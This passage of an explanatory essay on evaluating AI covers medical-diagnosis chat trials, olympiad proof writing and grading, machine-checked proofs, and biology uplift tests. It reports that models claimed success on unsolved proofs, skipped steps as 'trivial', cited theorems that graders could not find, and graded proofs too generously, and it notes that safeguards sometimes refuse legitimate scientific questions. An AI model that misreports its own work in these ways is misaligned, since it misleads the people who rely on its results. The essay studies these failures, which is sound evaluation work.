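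Identical conditions put only the people at a disadvantage, as happened with Microsoft's transcribers and the radiologists who competed with CheXNet. The result is a fair comparison of two ways to run a text-based service, but it doesn't show whether the model or the people would do better in a consulting room.

Most of the scenarios also involved a real illness. Primary care is mostly about ruling illness out, but only ten scenarios were designed mainly to test that. In separate simulations, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had a poor command of English.

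Google has since widened the channel in stages. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025), the actors could upload photographs of skin problems, heart tracings and medical documents during the chat. Across 105 scenarios, specialists rated AMIE above the doctors on 7 of 9 measures of handling this material and on 29 of 32 others. Low-quality pictures reduced the doctors' accuracy more than AMIE's. Both sides had more information about the patient in this version, but the doctors were still handicapped by having to type.

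In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE treated the same patients over several visits. Its treatment plans were "non-inferior" to the doctors', meaning they passed the half of an equivalence test that rules out their being worse by more than a set margin. AMIE's plans were more appropriate than the doctors' after the first visit, but the doctors caught up at later ones. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) introduced a version that holds simulated consultations by live video, which is much closer to how doctors work remotely.

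### A trial with real patients

Between April and November 2025, AMIE questioned 100 real adult patients at a primary care clinic in Boston (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). The patients had urgent but not life-threatening complaints and chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment. A doctor watched each chat live and could stop it. Most of the patients then saw a fully qualified doctor, and the rest saw a trainee or a nurse practitioner.

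This time, the clinicians worked as usual. They met patients in person or remotely, could read their medical records and could examine those who came in. AMIE had only the text of its chat. Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed each patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had included it among its suggestions for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and ranked it first for 55.

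Other doctors compared the diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE and the clinicians without being told which came from which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or in how appropriate (p = 0.1) and safe (p = 1.0) the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly higher for practicality and cost. Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE suggested broader and more expensive investigations because it knew less about each patient.

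AMIE's clear lead in text chat had thus disappeared, but we can't tell how much of this was due to the interface, because other things had also changed. The patients were real, the clinicians had more information than AMIE, and AMIE was a newer version. The clinicians also often had AMIE's help. They received its conversation and suggested diagnoses before the appointment, and in more than half of the cases where they had read this material and answered a survey, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did.

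The same overlap slightly inflates the figure of 88 out of 98. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it usually rested on the opinion of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list. For the other 46, whose diagnosis a test did confirm, AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though not significantly.

Brodeur and colleagues report no equivalence test, so their finding of no significant difference also has the weakness of earlier parity claims. To hide the source, they cut the lists of diagnoses to equal length and had a model rewrite all the plans in one format. The raters still offered a guess about the source in 84% of cases. They were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of those in which they guessed, so an opinion about AI could have influenced their ratings.

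The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. This is encouraging, but 100 chats are too few to rule out a modest risk. If 3% of chats needed stopping, 100 chats would still pass without a stop about one time in 20. Brodeur and colleagues report three cases in which supervisors stepped in with comments, including one in which AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the peer-reviewed version in October 2026. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

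Real patients generally rated their conversations with AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies. They found it polite and attentive, but fewer than half thought it seemed honest or would keep their information confidential. A simulation could easily miss this difference, because an actor has no private medical history to protect.

The trial, which Google's parent company paid for, also left out many of the patients who are hardest to question. The clinic excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. Participants had to have a computer and speak English as their main language, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. Because staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, the trial could not test whether AMIE would recognise one, which is among the most important things a doctor has to find out by asking.

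## Giving final answers and writing proofs in mathematics

Strong American school students can take the AIME, a contest of 15 questions whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. The best of them go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems over two days and requires full proofs. By early 2025, leading language models matched or beat top students on the AIME and similar contests, but nobody had yet tested them on a new USAMO.

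Most mathematics benchmarks, like the AIME, ask for a final answer because software can check a number against a key instantly, whereas an expert has to read a proof line by line. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of a research-level proof is hard to establish without expert review. A whole number under 1,000 is also hard to guess blindly. But a solver can reach the right number by spotting a pattern or through a flawed argument, and the answer alone doesn't show how the solver found it.

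### A right answer from a few cases

The fifth problem of the 2025 USAMO asks for which positive whole numbers k the expression

[C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k] / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n. Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For n = 3 these numbers are 1, 3, 3 and 1, so with k = 2 the expression is (1 + 9 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5. A solver might start by working out a few more values:

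| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | 4/3 | 2 | 10/3 | 6 |
| n = 3 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| n = 4 | 16/5 | 14 | 346/5 | 362 |

The columns for k = 2 and k = 4 contain only whole numbers, and the other two don't. The obvious guess is "all even k", which is correct.

It is easy to prove that no odd k works. For n = 2 the expression is (2^k + 2)/3. Odd powers of 2 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so for odd k the numerator leaves a remainder of 1 and the expression is not an integer. Proving that every even k works is harder because the result must hold for every n, and the table checks only six of these infinitely many combinations of k and n. A solver who stopped here would get full marks on a benchmark that asks only for k, but very few marks at the USAMO.

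A pattern that holds in small cases can also fail in larger ones. If we join every pair of points on a circle with a straight line, the lines divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. Doubling predicts 32 regions for six points, but the maximum is 31. A contest question about five points, graded only on the final answer, would give full marks to someone who used the incorrect doubling rule.

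### The spring 2025 tests

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the six USAMO problems to reasoning models within hours of the problems' release and later added newer models, eleven in all. Each model tried each problem four times. The four graders had been on their countries' International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) teams or had reached the last stage of selection. Two of them independently marked each solution out of seven points, so the maximum score for the six problems was 42.

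The May version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models, including o1-pro, Claude 3.7 and the original DeepSeek-R1, averaged 2.0 or less. Only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. On the problem about even k, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven.

Three of the four best models came out after the problems were public, so their training data may have included solutions. In some of the later cases, the graders also knew which models they were marking. If anything, both would tend to inflate the scores. The study has no scores for the students who took the same exam, so it shows that the models wrote bad proofs but not how much worse they did than people.

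The models were good at algebra and arithmetic. Their most common fault was a step that didn't follow, and some called a crucial step "trivial" and skipped it. They often checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders couldn't find. Students usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models claimed success in all but two attempts, both by o3.

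Petrov and colleagues found that many models boxed a final answer even when the problem asked only for a proof. They traced this to training, in which developers had rewarded models for correct final answers, which must be put in a box so that software can find them. On the problem about even k, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then boxed the number 2. A benchmark that checked only the box would have marked it wrong, so grading only final answers can also miss something a model got right.

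*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) compared answers and proofs on the same problems. It used 455 problems from the IMO shortlists, and seven evaluators with olympiad medals or research training marked the solutions. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 3.8% of its solutions fully correct. On problems with a definite final answer, it gave the right answer 63.2% of the time, but none of those solutions was fully correct. For o3-mini, 48.3% of the answers were right, and 14.3% of those came with a correct solution. The models generalised from examples and used trial and error more often on problems with a final answer.

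These percentages probably rest on few problems, since 63.2% is 12 out of 19. Even if DeepSeek's figure comes from only 12 right answers, it is unlikely that more than about a fifth of such answers had a sound argument behind them. Anyone who inferred from contest scores in early 2025 that the models could write olympiad proofs was badly mistaken. The *Reasoning Jury* results described earlier suggest that the link between right answers and sound arguments has since become much closer.

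### How quickly the gap closed

In July 2025, four months after that USAMO, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, the threshold for a gold medal. The models wrote full proofs in ordinary language. The contest's markers graded Google's proofs, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Hundreds of students had sat the same paper under the same marking scheme, so the models' results could be compared with human scores, which the spring tests had not allowed. RedNote, a Chinese model, got a perfect score at the 2026 IMO, according to Coda Story.

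Scores on hard final-answer questions rose just as fast. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems from the research group Epoch AI, and its hardest tier, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and specifies that it is for a second version of the tier, so the 2025 and 2026 scores are not for exactly the same set of questions.

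FrontierMath marks only the final answer, so this rise alone couldn't show that models had learned to write proofs. Better evidence comes from First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics. In October 2026 it gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. The known solutions were at most 12 pages long. Thirty experts graded the anonymised proofs. GPT-6 Astra on its own got seven right, for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that uses Astra as its base model, got nine right for $1,888. Both had solved two fewer in the previous round. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 made major errors in every proof.

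Ten problems are too few for a precise score. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. But these were research problems and specialists marked the solutions, so this test was far harder than the one on which most models scored under 5% in spring 2025.

### Rewarding the argument

Developers have published only part of their methods. Google DeepMind said it trained its IMO model on theorem-proving data and let it explore several lines of argument at once. ProofCouncil's lead over Astra alone suggests that using more computation on each problem also helps.

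*QED-Nano* (2026) describes one change in more detail, for a small model that learned to prove hard theorems. Its training used GRPO, a method that many developers had already used with final answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt i gets a reward r_i. The method compares this with the rest of the group:

advantage_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

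Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose four attempts at the USAMO problem all give the answer "even k", but only one proves it. If the reward depends on the answer alone, all four get 1, so the model learns nothing from the one good proof. If a grader instead reads the whole text and awards 6, 0, 0 and 0, the proof has a large positive advantage. In *QED-Nano* the grader is another language model.

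Such a grader has to put the attempts in roughly the right order, but it doesn't have to be strict. If it gives every attempt one mark too many, the rewards become 7, 1, 1 and 1, the average rises by one, and the advantages stay the same. A grader can therefore be good enough for training but useless for reporting a score.

Petrov and colleagues had suggested that methods like GRPO "may currently be insufficient" for tasks that need careful logic, but the same method could be used with a different reward. They limited their claim to current models, and their data already suggested that the gap might not last. DeepSeek-R1 went from 2.0 points to 12.6 between its January and May versions, though the May version may have seen the solutions. Mahdavi and colleagues concluded more broadly that LLMs "are incapable of verifying" solutions written by LLMs. A test of five models can't support such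 a general statement. It showed what those models did after one kind of training, and readers who took it for a limit of the technology were soon proved wrong.

### Models as graders of proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues had good reason to distrust the models then available as graders. They showed models a correct solution and one with an obvious fallacy, and told them that exactly one was right. The models picked the correct one between 46% and 57% of the time, about what guessing would give.

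Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of good marking, then had them grade the USAMO attempts. This table shows average totals out of 42 for some of the solvers:

| Solver | Human graders | Claude 3.7 as grader | o3-mini as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
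| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |

The marks from o3-mini were too high and ranked the models in the wrong order. It gave its best mark to QwQ, which human graders had given almost no points. The marks from o4-mini were closer to the human ones, but they were too high by an average of 8.5 points for the four OpenAI models and 2.8 for the other seven. Since o4-mini is also an OpenAI model, it may have given higher marks to work that resembled its own.

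That preference seems to matter less in newer tests. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared model graders with experts on university-level proofs, controlling for proof quality. The model graders generally gave inflated marks but hardly favoured models from their own family. In *GTBench* (2026), which uses graph theory problems, GPT-4o passed 82% of GPT-5's proofs and three human experts passed 81%. The match didn't extend to weaker solvers; in one setting, GPT-4o passed 9% of Llama 3.3's proofs and the experts passed none. Even for GPT-5, the match is only in the number of proofs passed, so GPT-4o and the experts may have passed different ones.

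Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to grading proofs automatically. According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best cheap open-weight graders agree with the reference verdicts as well as the strongest models do, at 1% to 10% of the price. Requiring unanimous verdicts to pass a proof, rather than a majority, lets fewer bad proofs through but rejects more good ones.

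Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest recent test in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, producing 48 flawed solutions that should each lose a certain number of marks. Two human annotators gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a version of κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human marks that well.

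The same study improved the models' marking by changing the procedure. The model first argues for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then judges how fair each argument is and devotes more attempts to the marks that look most plausible. This raised agreement by 26.4% over the best earlier method. The test covers only six problems, and a subtle error planted in a good proof may be harder to find than the mistakes in a bad one. Model graders clearly do better than chance, but a research result needs a stricter check than they can yet provide.

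### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program can check every step against the rules of logic. A Lean proof is about as wide a channel as an evaluator could want for judging correctness, because it records the whole argument and no human grader has to check each step. Lean would reject a solution to the USAMO problem that checked six cases and asserted the rest without proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original theorem.

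Failure in Lean is weaker evidence about a model's mathematical reasoning than success is. As Petrov and colleagues point out, a minor error can make an otherwise valid proof fail, and a model may reason well in English but write poor Lean.

Machine-checked proofs became important in 2026 as models moved on to open problems. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough. Five weeks later, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* judged it the first AI proof that a top journal would probably have accepted if people had written it.

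In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can give infinite speeds. The company had the proof certified in Lean, which Scientific American says "all but guarantees its correctness". In October OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The model found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed the next day.

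A certificate doesn't record how a proof was found. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this, and checking the proof in Lean can't settle the dispute. It also can't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, what the attempts cost, or how much people helped. Terence Tao raised these objections to the announced successes in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians.

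In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set up a test that avoids most of these problems. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős, based on their interest and difficulty. Five AI models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help and on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%), and the other four models settled none.

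Two out of 68 is not significantly better than none, so the test doesn't establish that Astra is the best of the five. It does show that the famous successes don't imply a high success rate on open problems. The score would be low for an exam, but people had tried all 68 problems and solved none, and people and models had already removed easier ones from the list. Given what happened to the USAMO scores, it would be rash to use 3% to predict future scores.

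### Solving a problem and understanding it

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that models can solve major open problems, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of insight because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and put into textbooks. If companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, solving problems is no longer a good measure of understanding.

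This argument is about construct validity, and it holds even when every proof is correct. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* gives an example. In 2016 he proved a weaker form of a theorem in quantum computing, and he later tried GPT-5.5 on the stronger form but got little out of it. About a month later, OpenAI sent him a proof. He presumes it is correct because there is reportedly a Lean version, but he expects to need time to understand it. He found the company's account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

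Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that people learn a great deal from working on a problem, even if they fail. But he objects to ranking understanding and problem-solving as goals. Some mathematicians want understanding mainly so that they can solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding, and he doesn't think either group has the wrong temperament. Mathematicians who mainly want to know whether a statement is true get much of what they want from a checked proof.

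Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two further objections. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely build on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, is thousands of pages long, more than one person can fully absorb. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but notes that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for output, so it is odd to blame machines for being good at producing it.

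Nguyen's point is right about individual theorems but weaker for a whole field. A mathematician who uses the classification without reading it relies on colleagues who understand its parts and can say where it applies. There may be no such colleagues yet for a new machine proof. Lean can check the proof, but it can't teach mathematicians how the proof works or where it applies.

Doğan also doubts that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without improving in other respects. The First Proof results suggest that, for now, AI is worse at explaining proofs than at finding them. The reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. ProofCouncil, built on the same model, had adequate citations in seven, but even its writing was often poor. The reviewers did find that frontier models cited earlier work much better than in previous rounds.

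## Answering biology questions and working in a laboratory

In biology, someone still has to carry out the experiment that a correct answer describes, and may fail even with good advice, whereas a correct proof in mathematics is the finished product. The difference matters when AI developers try to judge whether a model could help someone without laboratory training make a biological weapon.

Nobody can test this directly, so developers and governments mostly use written tests about laboratory work. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, many leading AI companies have committed to testing their models regularly for dangerous abilities, including chemical and biological ones. Luca Righetti writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. That is enough time for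 a written test but not for a laboratory study. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have adopted stronger protections because of certain models' scores on such tests.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, contains questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except LLMs and colleagues. They got 22.2% of the questions right. OpenAI's o3, a model from spring 2025, got 44% and outperformed 94% of the virologists, even on questions from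 their own specialties.

The strict marking makes everyone's score look low. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting a question with m statements entirely right is

p^m

With five statements, the experts' score of 22.2% corresponds to judging 74% of the statements correctly, and the model's 44% corresponds to 85%. Someone who flipped a coin for every statement would score 3%. The model scored about twice as high as the experts, but its lead on single statements is smaller.

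The format also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier version of the test, with one right answer to pick per question, and gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) lists scores on the harder version of 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. Scores on the easier version may have been too close to its ceiling to show the improvement, although it also had a slightly different set of questions.

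These results show that a model can answer an expert's question better than most experts can under the same restrictions. A novice may not know which question to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and has to do the laboratory work by hand.

### A trial in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a laboratory run by the research organisation Active Site. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to LLMs and the internet and 76 to have access to the internet only.

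For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came in five days a week for four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using LLMs, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The LLM group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

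Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had chosen the completion of three core tasks as the main outcome. One of these was cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing:

| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, participants with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

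The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, but only the difference in cell culture was near statistical significance. The LLM group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and two-sided tests would roughly double the small p-values. Because Hong and colleagues also compared the groups on several tasks, the cell culture result is suggestive rather than firm.

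The main result depends on nine people. If two more participants in the LLM group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The ratio of the two completion rates is

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79

with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit LLMs cutting a novice's chance to a quarter and also fit LLMs more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more completions, at 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. With the low rate they actually saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

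Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches the earlier one by coincidence.) If 10% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 14% would succeed with LLMs, though the true figure could be from 7% to 26%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. It suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than not and that a very large one is unlikely.

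Recording only whether participants finished a task also hides how far the others got. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps a larger share of the LLM group than of the other group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because only people who complete one step can complete the next. Even so, Hong and colleagues estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people get further.

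The trial is more conclusive about whether the danger is as large as experts had expected. Biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet group would finish, a gain of 15 percentage points. The 95% interval for the actual difference runs from roughly −10 to +7 points, which rules out a gain that large. It does not rule out the predicted ratio of 2.25, because doubling a very small chance adds only a few points. A doubling could still matter to someone worried about a few dangerous people among many who might try.

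### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the weak result is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily get from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which fits this explanation. Another explanation is that participants used the models badly. 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. But people who used LLMs more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

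The models also gave bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the policy institute RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the chats and laboratory notebooks. They looked at a task in which participants had to choose materials and a method at the computer before starting at the bench. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the LLM group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them produced the right result, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

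However, many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who had requested anything used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used a wrong method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice might not have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. But much of the failure that had looked like poor lab technique came from mistakes people had made earlier, while planning at the computer.

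The 2025 result is a poor guide to current models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the serious mistakes that earlier models made and cope better with badly written prompts. They think a new trial could find a larger benefit, but they tested only the models' advice, not whether novices could carry it out.

### Novices at a computer

In a trial with no laboratory work, Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with ample time and up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using LLMs and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each was assigned to one of these conditions and usually did one longer task. The models came from the same period as those in the laboratory trial.

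Access to LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without LLMs and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%. The comparison with experts is less secure than the comparison between novices with and without LLMs, because the VCT result is based on only ten novices and the experts had at most half an hour per question.

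Models alone often did better than novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 49.2%, experts 32.5% and novices with LLMs 25.3%. Much of the novices' gain could have come from copying the model's answers, and they would have gained more by copying them more often. In a laboratory, nobody can hand in a model's answer as the result, which is probably one reason the two trials had such different results.

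One long-form virology test showed no gain. Novices averaged 58.2% with the internet alone and 53.4% with LLMs, a difference that was not significant. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, so an LLM could not help by finding it. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to answer. This exception is therefore weak evidence that LLMs don't help with long tasks, but it suggests that their benefit depends on what materials the novice already has.

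Other recent tests cover more than the VCT but still involve no laboratory work. Lee and colleagues asked seven models to choose suitable software for biological research. Many scored around 80% when the question named a function, but all did worse when it described a realistic research situation. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. The paper argues that older tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while real laboratories produce failed experiments and ambiguous images. Such a test can show whether a model interprets results well, but not whether a novice would obtain useful results.

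### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

A low score on a written test can be more informative than a high one. Answering a multiple-choice question about an experiment should be easier than guiding a novice through it, so a model that fails the test is unlikely to be able to guide a novice, but a model that passes may not be able to either.

Suppose that half of all models could help a novice to succeed. Of these dangerous models, 95% pass a certain written test, but so do 60% of the others. A pass then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 50% to only

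0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

A failure lowers it to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 11%

*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a similar example with invented numbers. An imaginary developer decides beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has this ability, and would lead to further tests.

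To rule out a danger in this way, evaluators must get the best performance they can from the model. If a model scores badly because it refuses to answer, its score is weak evidence about its ability. In the invented example, if refusals turned half of all passes into failures, a failure would lower the probability only to 43%. In practice, leading models often refused the questions Lee and colleagues asked, or a content filter blocked them. The test also has to cover knowledge a novice would need, because a model could fail irrelevant questions and still help the novice.

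Righetti, who also co-authored the laboratory trial, points out that developers used to rely on models scoring below experts on tests to help rule out risks. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the tests can no longer support that conclusion. The laboratory trial cannot simply replace them. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst a model could do, because newer models, better tools or more skilled users might achieve more.

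### Acting on a written score

The best reason to act on high written scores is that better evidence comes late. A team of four took more than a year to prepare and run the laboratory trial, and companies released four new leading models while it was under way. Safeguards also take months to build. METR therefore recommends that companies develop them before a trial shows an urgent need, and that researchers run new trials about twice a year to check what the written scores mean. Money is apparently not the main obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for another set of biology tests.

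Jia, Bostock and Mak add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026) that inexperience is weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the internet group learned cell culture without a teacher, which researchers had expected to be difficult. But very few people in either group finished all three core tasks, and participants did not have to deal with difficulties such as obtaining equipment and joining the tasks into one continuous project.

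The case against restrictions based on a written score is that the score measures the quality of advice, and the only large laboratory trial found no significant gain from having that advice. Safeguards also sometimes refuse legitimate questions from scientists, and weak safeguards may achieve little. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, though this is also an argument for better ones.

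How seriously to take a high score depends partly on whether the developer can correct a mistake. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten or loosen safeguards as evidence comes in, so precautions based on a written test score are easy to defend. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take them back, so waiting for a trial before taking precautions is much riskier. The score doesn't justify a public claim in either case that novices can now make dangerous viruses.

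### What developers disclose

Readers can judge such decisions only if they know how a company obtained its scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for what a company should disclose in the report it publishes with a new model. Besides the details about human participants mentioned earlier, the company should report how long people had for the test, how long they took, what motivated them to do well, and how uncertain their score is. If people had too little time or too little reason to try, their score will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

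All of this must appear in the model report itself, even if someone else measured the human score and published the details. A company without a human baseline must explain why one would be impractical or uninformative, and offer another comparison, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts. The standard covers only disclosure, so a company could meet every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as readers could see its flaws.

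Reed and colleagues checked spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard, which did not exist when the companies wrote these three reports. Of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully met each of eight, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing in full how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

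For the VCT, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports gave the experts' score but no labelled confidence intervals, while Google's gave intervals but no expert score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Google models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

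Reed and colleagues point out that even this comparison was flawed. The experts had answered a version of the VCT that required them to select every true statement, while Gemini only had to pick one right answer. A reader who saw just the two percentages would have overestimated Gemini's lead. Google could have prevented this by reporting the experts' score and saying that they had taken a harder test.

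The three reports were among the most detailed available at the time, so they probably make the industry look better than it was. The three people who checked them had also helped write the standard, and some of their judgements were subjective, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before publishing.

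## Scoring alike on benchmarks and doing paid work

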